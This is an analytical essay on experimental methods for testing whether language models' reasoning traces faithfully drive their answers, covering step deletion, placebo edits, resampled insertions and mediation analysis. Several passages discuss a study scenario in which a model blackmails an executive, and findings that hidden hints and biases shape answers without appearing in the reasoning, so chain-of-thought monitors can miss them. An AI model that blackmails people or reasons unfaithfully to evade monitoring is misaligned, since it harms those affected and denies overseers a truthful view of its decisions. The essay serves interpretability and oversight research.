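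The surviving steps are enough for the right answer, but they may not be the ones the answer originally depended on. In the example with the chairs, either the calculation or the note is enough, so the procedure keeps whichever one it tries to remove second.

Another solution is to delete every mention of an idea at once. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) does this with traces in which a model chooses a move in a game. It removes all the paragraphs that explore the chosen move, along with any comparison that mentions it. It then restores the paragraphs about the model's own moves, followed by those about the opponent's replies. Every version omits the stated final decision so that the model can't copy it, and the baseline omits only that decision.

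Zhao and colleagues deal with repetition by corrupting the earlier text. Their True-Thinking Score is the average size of the necessity and sufficiency measures defined earlier, so it tests each step twice, once with the steps before it intact and once with their figures altered. They alter the step itself by adding a random whole number between −3 and 3 to its figures, or by deleting the step if it has none. In the chairs example, the note's necessity is near zero because the model can still take 68 from the calculation. When the calculation is altered to give 70, the model's answer may depend on whether the note gives 68 or 71, and the sufficiency measure can detect this.

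Most steps score close to zero. On competition maths, the steps of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged about 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the steps together largely preserved the accuracy of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Deleting many steps at once is a useful check because it would expose content that scored low only because other steps repeated it.

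The sufficiency term also appears to add something. Zhao and colleagues used their scores to find a direction in a model's activations that makes it use or disregard a step. In the two tests, a direction based on the full score changed 38.0% and 62.5% of answers, compared with 10.0% and 41.6% for one based on necessity alone.

A step that states the final answer can score highly on sufficiency because the model copies it, a problem that *The Last Word Often Wins* describes. The measure also requires corrupting the earlier steps, so a high score shows that the model could use the step if everything before it were wrong, but the model may not have used it in the original trace, where the earlier steps were intact.

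### Removing failed branches

Feng and colleagues found that traces with more failed steps were less often right, and they also tested the effect of removing those steps. They took 80 wrong traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by GPT-oss-120B on competition maths problems, and had Claude 3.7 mark the abandoned approaches, or failed branches. Each model then continued eight times from three versions of the trace. The first version ended after the failed branch, the second ended just before it, and the third replaced it with a short summary of the failed attempt. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

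| Model | Failed branch | Kept | Removed | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias later reasoning even after the model has abandoned them.

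The design is better than a comparison with the original traces, all of which were wrong, because every version gets fresh continuations. It shows that the models did better on these traces without the branch. But Feng and colleagues chose the traces because they ended in wrong answers, and in such traces the chance of success has usually fallen along the way. Cutting back to an earlier point partly restores the model's ordinary success rate, whatever the deleted text contains.

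Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. It begins with ordinary reasoning, such as setting up equations. After that, half the traces have an 80% chance of success and the other half have a 20% chance. Four fifths of the traces that fail come from the second group.

| Traces | Success when continuing after the stretch | Success when continuing from before it |
|---|---|---|
| Ended wrong | 32% | 50% |
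| Ended right | 68% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

Deleting the equations adds 18 points in traces that ended wrong and subtracts 18 points in traces that ended right. An experimenter who tested only the first group would conclude that setting up equations is harmful.

This happens with any stretch of text. Let V be the chance of a right answer from a given point in the trace. Averaged over all traces, V is the same before and after a stretch, because the model's own sampling produces the text in between. Among the traces that end wrong,

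gain from cutting = average of (V after − V before)² / share of traces that end wrong

In the example, V moves by 0.3 in either direction, so the gain is 0.3² / 0.5 = 0.18. A square can't be negative, so cutting can't lower the average success of wrong traces, provided that whoever picks the stretch to cut doesn't look at what comes later.

It's hard to know how much of Feng and colleagues' gain comes from removing abandoned attempts. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that errors start at a few early points and then spread through otherwise coherent reasoning. Cutting back past such a point would help even if the deleted text contained no abandoned attempt.

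One comparison in their table does support their interpretation. With the last failed branch removed but the earlier ones kept, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 23.8% of the time, compared with 20.9% from just after the first failed branch. For GPT-oss-120B, the figures were 27.3% and 28.1%. So the chance of success dropped by 8 to 14 points across each of these two branches but hardly changed between them. If wrong traces simply got worse throughout, we would expect a drop there too. This evidence is weaker if many traces had only one failed branch, which would then be both the first and the last. Claude had also read how each trace ended, which may have led it to mark the stretches where things went wrong.

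The summaries are a partial control because they start from the same earlier point as the version with the branch removed. Telling the model about the failed attempt lowered the score by only 1 to 2 points in three of the four comparisons, and by 7 points at GPT-oss-120B's first failed branch. Knowing about a failure therefore seems to do little harm in most cases, but the summaries can't show whether the full text of a failed branch is worse than other text of the same length.

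A simple control would be to take the same wrong traces and cut stretches of equal length, at similar positions, that contain no failed branch. If accuracy still rose by 8 to 14 points, the gain would not be specific to failed branches. A more decisive experiment would use traces chosen without regard to how they ended and have someone mark the branches after seeing only the text up to the end of each branch. In such a sample, cutting an average stretch should make no difference to accuracy, so a clear gain from cutting failed branches would be good evidence for the claim.

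*ROM* (2026) includes a control of this sort. Its method detects when a model is overthinking, cuts the trace there and asks for the answer. The paper compares this with cuts that retain about the same share of the reasoning but ignore its content. The choice of where to cut clearly mattered in this case, as the method's accuracy was 6.7 to 16.0 points higher than with cuts at a fixed fraction of the trace and 9.5 to 21.3 points higher than with random cuts.

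Even if failed branches do harm on average, deleting all of them could sometimes remove something useful. *ARBOR* (2026) examined traces on the 24 Game, a puzzle of combining four numbers to make 24. In 6.9% of cases where the model abandoned a branch, that branch contained the trace's own solution.

### Placebo edits and unedited reruns

A placebo edit is of the same kind, length and position as the real edit, but lacks the content under test. For an inserted sentence about survival, it might be an equally long remark about the order of the emails. A full experiment also needs an unedited arm, in which the model continues from the same point with its own text unchanged. Then

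effect of the content = P(outcome | real edit) − P(outcome | placebo edit)

effect of editing as such = P(outcome | placebo edit) − P(outcome | no edit)

Suppose a researcher takes traces that ended in correct answers, corrupts one step in each, and finds that 80% of the new continuations are correct, a drop of 20 points. Suppose also that 92% of continuations are correct with no edit and 88% with a placebo edit. Then sampling a new ending accounts for 8 points of the drop, editing as such for 4, and the corrupted content for the other 8.

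Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all their models had solved, and they attribute the remaining errors entirely to the edits. But a model that solves a problem once may fail on the next attempt, so some of those errors might have occurred without the edits. This is the same selection problem as with the failed branches, but in the other direction, because a model tends to do worse when it restarts from an earlier point in a trace that ended correctly.

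Their figures on length show why an unedited arm is useful. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote traces more than four times their original length after each of the seven edits, including the insertion of a correct step written by another model. A shared cause, perhaps the restart itself, seems more likely than seven separate effects of content. Lanham and colleagues' added mistakes raise a similar question. The model wrote a new ending after each mistake, and some of those endings might have led to a different answer even without the mistake.

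Position matters because early edits tend to do more damage than late ones. Macar and colleagues repeated their sentence insertions at randomly chosen positions as a control. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) suppressed the steps that an attribution method rated most influential, and compared the effect with that of suppressing other steps at matched positions. The difference between the two effects was positive in 33 cases and negative in 37. Without the matched steps, any change in the answers could have seemed to confirm that the method had found the important steps.

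Length and plausibility need matching too. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, kept each corrupted trace within two tokens of the original's length and limited how much more surprising it could be to the model. They also used paraphrases as controls. They measured the model's margin, meaning how far it preferred the right answer to the best alternative, and calculated the percentage that corruption removed:

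loss = (margin with clean trace − margin with corrupted trace) / |margin with clean trace| × 100

On school maths, two of the three models Ye and colleagues tested lost more than 96% of the margin. On logic puzzles, Gemma-2-9B was right 99% of the time, but its average loss was −52.5%, so corruption made it more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't rely on its written reasoning. But they also deleted everything after the corrupted step, and the missing text may account for part of the change. Testing a clean trace cut at the same point would separate the effect of the corruption from the effect of the deletion.

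A placebo can itself do harm. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) tested whether giving an AI agent a compact version of its past reasoning makes its later reasoning shorter. The median reduction was 39.2%. As a control, the researchers paraphrased the past reasoning at 90 to 110% of its original length, and the median length of the later reasoning rose by 0.7%. But the paraphrases also lowered the number of successful runs from 68 out of 69 to 59, so the researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole contrast to the length of the history. Paraphrasing was also the most consistently harmful edit in von Recum and colleagues' experiments, which makes it a risky placebo for reasoning models. It would be safer to use several kinds of placebo and check that each gives about the same result as the unedited arm.

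## Checking whether an edit changed the mechanism it was meant to measure

A placebo edit measures the disturbance that any edit causes, but not a reaction that only the real edit provokes. Suppose an experimenter changes a correct digit in a trace to a wrong one. The model may detect the conflict with the surrounding numbers and reach the answer another way, even though it would have used the correct digit. The experimenter would then see no effect from changing a step that does affect the answer in ordinary runs.

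### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues tested whether the origin of an inserted sentence changes its effect. They used the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, and inserted sentences that might put the model off, such as an expression of doubt, an ethical concern or a suggestion to pause. The sentences came from four sources:

- the researchers, who wrote them by hand
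- another model's traces
- the same model's traces, but from a different context
- the model itself at that exact point, where it generated a batch of candidates and the researchers kept those whose embeddings were close to the intended meaning

Only the last kind is on-policy, meaning text that the model would plausibly have produced from that prefix. The three off-policy kinds barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing on average. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

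The researchers also compared the 128 characters before each inserted sentence with the 128 after it to see whether the model continued as before, acknowledged the sentence or changed its plan.

| Source of sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Acknowledged | Plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Acknowledged | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
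| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as handwritten ones, but changed its plan in response to them only slightly more often. These local effects don't explain why the final outcomes differed so much. Part of the reason may be that the rate of plan changes includes changes in either direction. In one example, the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?" turned the model's attention from the executive's passcode to his affair. Off-policy sentences like this one may have pushed different runs in opposite directions, so that their effects cancelled out.

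Macar and colleagues conclude that off-policy edits can understate a trace's influence, because the model treats text that doesn't fit as an error and corrects it. The result for sentences from the same model partly supports this. They had the right style but had no more effect than handwritten ones, so the effect of resampled sentences depends on the context.

A different explanation is that the resampled sentences contained more than the intended meaning. Suppose a model blackmails in 80% of runs from a certain point when nothing is inserted. When it writes an ethical concern there, in 70% of cases it adds "I could write to the board instead", which lowers the rate to 30%. In the other 30% of cases it writes only "But is that ethical?", which lowers the rate to 75%. The resampled sentences then reduce blackmail by 36.5 percentage points on average, while a handwritten "But is that ethical?"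 reduces it by 5. The whole gap comes from the suggestion about the board, and a handwritten sentence containing that suggestion would work as well as a resampled one that contains it.

The choice of positions could add to the gap. If the model never expresses an ethical concern at some positions, there is no on-policy sentence to insert there, so the resampled sentences will come mostly from positions where the model was already undecided.

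Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent construct insertions using the probabilities the model assigned to them. These still had less effect than resampled sentences. If improbable wording were the main reason handwritten sentences fail, more probable wording should have helped. The result therefore slightly favours the content explanation, although the agent's sentences may still have been less natural than the model's own. A direct test would be to reword each resampled sentence by hand while keeping every detail. The effect should survive if it comes from the content and disappear if it comes from the fit with the model's own writing.

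Off-policy text sometimes has more effect than resampled text. On maths problems, resampled sentences had no local effect 32.3% of the time, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. However, resampled sentences still scored highest on a 0-to-5 measure of the size of the local change, at 3.84 against 3.49 for handwritten ones. *Thought Editing* reports that inserting prewritten text steered models better than resampling in most of five settings, including blackmail, but its resampling only removed unwanted phrases and didn't add a chosen meaning.

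### Altered digits in three-digit addition

With blackmail, it's hard to say exactly what should happen if the model uses an inserted sentence. Arithmetic gives a precise prediction. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, adds two three-digit numbers. They put 256 pairs of numbers into a standard trace modelled on the way it usually writes. For 213 + 452, the central part would be

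213 + 400 = 613, 613 + 50 = 663, 663 + 2 = 665

If the model calculates 663 from the preceding 613, then changing that 613 to 713 should make it write 763. Across the steps tested, the model wrote the matching altered result 39.3% of the time on average. For the second addition, shown in this example, it did so 21.1% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum from the previous sentence, it copied an altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

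The running total appears twice in the trace, once as the result of the first addition and once at the start of the second. Altering only the first copy produced the matching result in 9.4% of cases, and altering only the second did so in 21.1%. When Kang and colleagues altered both, the figure was 100%, even though the new total contradicted the question. The model therefore followed the trace when the two copies agreed, so the low figures for single edits don't show that it mostly ignores its written working. When the copies disagreed, it usually got the number from somewhere else, probably by working it out from the original question.

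In a second experiment, the model wrote the rest of the trace freely after the edit. Two people labelled 60 of the continuations, and a language model labelled all 3,072.

| What the model did | Labelled by hand | Labelled by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that cancelled the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
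| Reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The final answer was right in 58 of the 60 cases according to the hand labels, so the added-mistake test would miss most of the differences between them. One continuation added 500 and subtracted 325 instead of adding 175, which makes sense only if the model already had the target total.

Kang and colleagues point out that an open correction is more ambiguous, because the model could find the error by checking the sum or by comparing it with an answer it has already worked out. We also can't tell from a continuation after an edit how the model would have reasoned without the edit. The hand-labelled sample has only 60 continuations, from five sums, so I would put more weight on the broad pattern than on the exact percentages.

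### Stopping the model from reacting to the edit

The remaining two experiments tested whether the edit changed how the model got its numbers. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Kang and colleagues left the text alone and replaced the model's internal state for one number, at one layer, with the state from a run where the altered number was correct. The model mostly wrote the altered result when the replacement was at layers 5 to 19, and mostly wrote the original result when it was at earlier or later layers.

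One proposed explanation is that the early layers compare a number with its context, so a change made after that comparison goes undetected. By the late layers, the model has already determined its result. However, a state copied from a middle layer may carry more than the digit from its original run, and that extra information could also make the change more effective.

The last experiment is more convincing. Attention patterns determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. The researchers recorded these patterns on 20 other sums and imposed them on the 256 edited traces. If the model normally reacts to an edit by drawing on different tokens, then patterns from unedited runs should prevent that reaction. As a control, they also imposed patterns from edited versions of the same 20 sums. The results for the second addition were:

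| Attention pattern | Matching altered result |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Imposed from edited runs | 14.7% |
| Imposed from unedited runs | 73.3% |

(The last figure matches the rate of open corrections only by coincidence.) Imposing a pattern from another sum can't explain the rise, because the control also imposed one and the rate fell. A fixed rule, such as using a number only if two copies agree, can't explain it either, because the attention patterns would then be much the same in edited and unedited runs. The edit seems to have changed which tokens the model relied on.

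The results were less clear at other steps. Imposing attention patterns from unedited runs generally made the model follow the altered digit more often, but at the step where it copies the final sum, patterns from either edited or unedited runs made it do so less often. At the first addition, patterns from edited runs led it to write apparently random numbers. Kang and colleagues suspect that imposing attention patterns damages the model's processing in general. The 73.3% therefore does not measure how much the model relies on that number in ordinary runs.

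They also removed what they call a "doubt" direction, which is associated with backtracking, from the model's activations. This raised the rate of matching results from 21.1% to 56.6%, while removing random directions of similar size made no meaningful difference. But edited and unedited runs hardly differed along the doubt direction, so they consider it unclear how the model marks a number as suspect.

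The study covers one easy task, and the model can probably add three-digit numbers without writing anything down. A small DeepSeek model followed altered digits much more often, and the errors in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* carried through more often on hard tasks. Kang and colleagues still expect similar reactions on harder tasks, since each step may be easy to check.

### Null results and positive results

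When an edit has no effect, the step may not matter, or the model may have repaired the damage. Let d be the effect the edit would have if the model never repaired it, and r the share of that effect that repair removes. Then

observed effect = (1 − r) × d

An observed effect of 21 percentage points could come from a 30-point effect of which the model repaired 30%, or from an 84-point effect of which it repaired 75%. The experiment alone can't distinguish them. A null result puts an upper limit on how much the edit changed the outcome, but not on how much the model uses the step when nothing is wrong with it.

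Discarding the runs with an open correction won't solve this. Of the 16 hand-labelled continuations without one, 2 (12.5%) carried the error through. The figure would be about 35% with the language model's labels, so the result depends on the labels used. Discarding runs based on what happens after the edit can also bias the result. It's better to keep the corrected runs in the main estimate and also report them separately.

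A positive result shows that the text can change the outcome under the conditions the edit creates, which may never arise otherwise. *Process or Result?* (2025) reports that tampering with the tokens at the end of the reasoning can lead models to ignore correct steps before them. We can't infer that models ordinarily ignore those steps, because the steps and the stated result usually agree in an unedited trace. Kang and colleagues also cite work in which manipulating an internal representation activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

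A positive result is more convincing when the new outcome matches the content of the edit. If the model writes 763 after the change to 713, that is much better evidence than an arbitrary wrong number, which could result from general disruption. In the blackmail scenario, a sentence recommending an appeal to the board should produce more appeals to the board as well as fewer threats.

### How often the model comments on the edit

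One check is to count how often the model objects to the inserted text, doubts it or starts again, and to compare that rate with the rates after a placebo edit and after no edit. A high rate of objections shows that the model is reacting to the edit. The length of the remaining trace is also worth comparing, because it grew so much after the edits by von Recum and colleagues.

A low detection rate is much less informative than a high one. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models. Without a warning that the reasoning trace might have been changed, the models detected changes no better than chance. With a warning, they usually did only modestly better, even when the second half of the trace was missing. When told that the trace contained an irrelevant extra step, they located it 42.5 to 89.5% of the time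 on one set of questions, but they located a paraphrased or deleted step less than 10% of the time. Asking a model whether its trace has changed will therefore reveal only the crudest edits.

A model can also resist inserted text without recognising that it was inserted. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used trivial choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, on which a model had a stable preference. The model was then given reasoning for the other option, written as if it were the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, went back to its usual choice or hedged in 48.6% of cases. In about half of those cases, it said the inserted text was its own when asked directly.

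Across the tested models, detecting the inserted text and resisting it were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08, so a model's failure to mention an edit is poor evidence that the edit was harmless. An unfamiliar style mainly affected detection, while a conflict with the model's preference mainly affected resistance. A model may resist text without treating it as foreign, since a strong preference could also outweigh reasoning the model wrote itself.

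Wang and colleagues also found that their evaluation software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and removing them substantially changed its answers. Experimenters should therefore inspect the exact text that reaches the model.

### How probable the inserted text was

Experimenters with access to the model's probabilities can measure how surprising an inserted sentence is. For a sentence of n tokens,

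average surprise = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token | prefix and earlier tokens of the sentence)

They can then compare this value with the values for sentences the model writes from the same prefix. A sentence far outside that range is off-policy, even if it looks natural to a person.

Surprising text can affect a model regardless of its content. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five chat models the same questions and had each model process all five sets of replies. Every model was more certain about the next token when processing its own replies than when processing another model's. They traced part of this effect to an internal signal of how unexpected the latest token was, and manipulating the signal changed the model's certainty. They studied ordinary replies, but if reasoning traces work the same way, inserting improbable text will make the continuation more variable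 even when the text is irrelevant.

Average surprise can hide a single very unlikely token. Suppose that in a ten-token sentence, nine tokens have a surprise of 0.1 and an altered digit has a surprise of 8. The average is only 0.89, which might be normal for that point in the trace, so the highest single-token surprise should be reported too. But the weak effects of the agent's insertions in the blackmail scenario suggest that matching probabilities removes only one source of disturbance.

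### Whether on-policy and off-policy versions agree

The most useful check is to run the experiment with both text the model generated itself (on-policy) and text from another source (off-policy), at the same positions and with content as similar as possible. For the on-policy version, researchers should report what share of the model's candidate sentences had the intended meaning, since a sentence the model rarely produces contributes little to its ordinary behaviour.

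If an edit has similar effects whether it uses foreign text or resampled sentences, neither the model's reaction to foreign text nor the extra content of the resampled sentences is likely to explain the result. This also applies when neither version has an effect, as with inserted survival sentences. Rejection of foreign text can't easily explain the null result for the resampled sentences, which strengthens the claim that writing survival sentences matters little.

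If only the resampled, on-policy version has an effect, the model may be rejecting the handwritten text, or the resampled sentences may contain something the handwritten text lacks. Rewording the resampled sentences would help distinguish these explanations. If only the handwritten, off-policy version has an effect, the researchers have found a way to steer the model but have little reason to think the same idea drives its behaviour in unedited traces.

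## Tracing a prompt's influence through the reasoning

Suppose adding the line "A professor thinks the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question makes the model pick B more often. The hint may have changed the written reasoning, which then led to B, or it may have affected the answer directly, regardless of the written reasoning. Mediation analysis treats the reasoning trace as the mediator and estimates how much of the hint's influence passes through it and how much is direct.

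### Crossing prompts with traces

An experimenter can generate the trace with one prompt and the answer with another:

P(a, b) = Σ p(trace | prompt b) × p(answer B | prompt a, trace)

The sum runs over all possible traces. P(a, b) is the chance of answer B when the model reads prompt a followed by a trace written under prompt b. To estimate it, the experimenter generates traces under prompt b, pastes them after prompt a and records the answers. Suppose the results are:

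| Prompt at the time of answering | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 20% | 50% |
| Hint | 45% | 60% |

total effect = P(hint, hint) − P(no hint, no hint) = 60 − 20 = 40 points

indirect effect = P(no hint, hint) − P(no hint, no hint) = 50 − 20 = 30 points

remaining direct effect = P(hint, hint) − P(no hint, hint) = 60 − 50 = 10 points

So 30 of the 40 points pass through the trace.

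The 45%, which this calculation doesn't use, gives a different split. Measured with the unhinted trace, the direct effect is 45 − 20 = 25 points, which leaves 15 for the trace. Both splits are correct. They differ because the hint adds 25 points when the trace doesn't already favour B, but only 10 when it does.

Researchers define the mediated effect differently. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* measures both the direct and mediated effects from the unhinted run, so in this example they would add up to 55 points, more than the total. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) credits the idea of a direct effect to Robins and Greenland and its formal version to Pearl. It defines the mediated effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which is 15 points here. A paper could therefore report that either 75% or 38% of the influence passes through the trace, for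 the same model and hint. Reporting all four cells avoids the ambiguity.

With a language model, researchers can observe the crossed cells just by pasting in a different trace. Medical researchers can't observe them, because no patient can take a drug and also have the blood pressure they would have had without it. They have to infer the outcome in that case using extra assumptions.

Pasting also has problems. A complete trace usually contains the answer, which the model can copy, so nearly all the influence will seem to pass through the trace. A trace that refers to the professor's opinion also makes little sense after a prompt that mentions no professor. Experimenters can deal with these problems by cutting each trace off before the answer and using only traces that never mention the hint, but the results then apply only to such traces.

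### Transplanting traces that never mention the hint

Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam questions with a professor's hint pointing to a wrong answer. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each one, they picked by hand a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then carried out three steps for every sentence in the trace:

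1. Cut the trace just after the sentence.
2. Paste the part before the cut after the same question without the hint.
3. Let the model continue 100 times and count how often it gives the hinted answer.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as they transplanted more of the trace. The rate usually climbed gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The transplanted text was also convincing enough that a model without the hint didn't immediately backtrack.

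The climb is weaker evidence of the hint's influence than it seems, because every transplanted trace ended in the hinted answer. In the worked example, the model picks B 20% of the time without a hint. If an experimenter transplanted only the unhinted traces that ended in B, the rate would also climb from 20% to nearly 100% by the point where the answer appears. The gradual rise might therefore be typical of how this model reaches any wrong answer. To find out, the researchers would need to compare these traces with unhinted ones that ended in the same answers.

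An even better approach would be to transplant traces whatever answer they reached. Averaged over all unhinted traces, the chance of B stays at 20% wherever the experimenter cuts. If the average for hinted traces rises above 20%, the hint must be responsible. In the example, this average would climb from 20% with nothing transplanted to 50% with the full reasoning, and the shape of the curve would show where in the trace the hint's influence builds up.

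"Wait" was 30% rarer under a hint across the full set of hinted and unhinted runs, so this finding doesn't depend on these selected traces. Because the experimenters decided which runs had the hint, the finding is good evidence that the hint changed the reasoning. Macar and colleagues take it to mean that hints affect whether the model backtracks. The finding doesn't show that using "Wait" less often led the model to give the hinted answer more often.

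### Nudged reasoning and answers already chosen

Macar and colleagues describe such traces as "nudged reasoning". As a model reasons, it repeatedly chooses which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to backtrack. On their account, the hint slightly biases many of these choices, and the biases add up. A monitor looking for lies might then find no false sentence. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the same idea, argues that nudges could produce some harmful behaviour but not complex scheming.

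The rival view is that the model has already chosen its answer and writes the trace to justify it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately sometimes answer yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time, even on realistic prompts with no planted hint. This suggests that a leaning towards "yes" or "no" can shape the argument.

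Transplants can't settle this disagreement. Even if the model wrote its reasoning to justify an answer it had already chosen, the arguments in it could persuade a model that never saw the hint, so the rate of hinted answers would rise either way. Macar and colleagues also point out that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which they see as a sign of genuine reasoning. But they studied the remaining cases, where the model could still be justifying an answer it had already chosen. They accept that their findings partly reflect justification after the fact.

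The crossed cell with the hinted prompt and the unhinted trace is more informative, because it shows the hint's effect when the hint hasn't influenced the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* estimates both crossed cells for runs in which a hint changed the answer and the trace didn't mention it. With a professor's hint, the indirect effect, which goes through the trace, was clearly above zero for three small models on three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma 3 4B on two of these sets, and smaller for Llama 3 8B on two.

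The type of hint made a clearer difference. The direct effect was generally larger when formatting code in the prompt revealed the suggested answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the answers to earlier examples and one option in the current question. For Qwen3-32B, traces written with the formatting-code hint made the hinted answer less likely, so any rise in hinted answers must have come from the direct effect.

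These estimates have an important weakness because the model used to judge whether a trace mentioned the hint caught only 31% of real mentions. Some of the traces classified as not mentioning the hint therefore probably did. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on traces containing none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions, but they don't report repeating the mediation analysis this way.

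In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the best evidence that models lean towards an answer before they start to reason. They trained probes on the activations of five small models at the last token before the trace, using four tasks with two possible answers each. The probes predicted the final answer with a score of about 0.99 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs.

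Yet these answers could still change. On the anachronism task, where the early prediction was nearly perfect, a misleading trace changed more than half of the answers in every model.

Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations along the probe's direction, which often flipped the answer, and did so more than random pushes of the same size. But they applied the push at every token after the prompt, including when the model gave its answer, so the experiment shows that the direction can affect the answer, but not that the model's state before the trace did affect it. In a reasoning model, neither kind of push flipped many answers.

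The traces from the flipped runs include examples of both routes. Some contained a false premise that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others contained correct premises followed by an answer that didn't follow from them, so the push must have affected the answer by a route other than the stated argument.

Nudging and early leanings are compatible, because an early leaning towards B could bias each later choice of fact or argument. The reasoning could still reverse that leaning, and how far it does seems to depend on whether the model can answer without reasoning.

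### Statistical mediation in the résumé study

Macar and colleagues used a different kind of mediation analysis in their résumé study of Qwen3-8B. Each of the eight résumés came in four versions, identical except for a name suggesting a Black or White woman or man. They compared the Black female and White male versions, using 500 traces per version, because earlier work had found the largest difference in decisions between these groups. The traces almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason for the decision.

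For each résumé, they fitted a regression:

interview = a + d × group + b₁ × sentence₁ + … + b₁₆ × sentence₁₆

Here "group" is 1 for the Black female version and 0 for the White male one. Each sentence variable is 1 if the trace contains a sentence from a particular cluster of similar sentences. The coefficient d is the difference between the groups that remains after adjusting for the sentences, so

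mediated share = (total difference − d) / total difference

The share averaged 77.5% across the eight résumés, and the mediation was statistically significant for five. An average of shares can be unstable because a résumé with a small total difference can have a very large or negative share.

Unlike resampling, the regression also assumes that, for a given résumé and name, nothing else influences both the sentences in the trace and the decision. The researchers chose the names but not the sentences, which the model generated. If an early doubt about the candidate leads both to a remark about overqualification and to a "no", the regression will treat the remark as a cause of the "no" even if it had no effect.

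An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose the interview rate is 40% for one group and 50% for the other, and the name affects the decision without acting through any sentence in the trace. A favourable remark appears in 90% of traces that end in "yes" and 10% of those that end in "no", but has no effect on the decision. The remark will therefore appear in 42% of the first group's traces and 50% of the second's, and a regression that includes it will attribute about 64% of the difference in interview rates to it. The false share would be even larger for sentences that only announce the decision.

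Resampling avoids the assumption, because the early doubt is present on both sides of the comparison. It gave more modest evidence in this study. Sentences that were more common for one group tended to push the decision the way that group's decisions differed, with a correlation of 0.25. This supports the idea that the names influenced decisions partly through the reasoning, but it doesn't measure how much. Transplanting traces between versions, with names and pronouns changed and the decision cut off, would estimate the share of the influence that passed through the reasoning without the regression's assumption.

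### Influence on answers that need the trace

If a model can't reach an answer without reasoning, the trace can't be a justification for an answer it already had. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, used this to test whether unmentioned influences can pass through the reasoning. They gave Qwen3-8B thyroid patients' records with 22 attributes and ten possible diagnoses. To measure an attribute's total effect, they deleted the sentence containing it and compared how often the model made the correct diagnosis. They also calculated the minimum share of correct answers that the attribute must have influenced:

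minimum share = (rate with attribute − rate without) / rate with attribute

In the earlier example, the hint must have influenced at least (60 − 20) / 60, or two thirds, of the runs that chose B. This assumes that the hint doesn't stop the model from reaching B for other reasons.

Bürger and colleagues focused on cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a reasoning trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a line about whether there was a query over the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. A model judge almost never found that the reasoning used either attribute, and the researchers agreed with its labels when they checked a sample.

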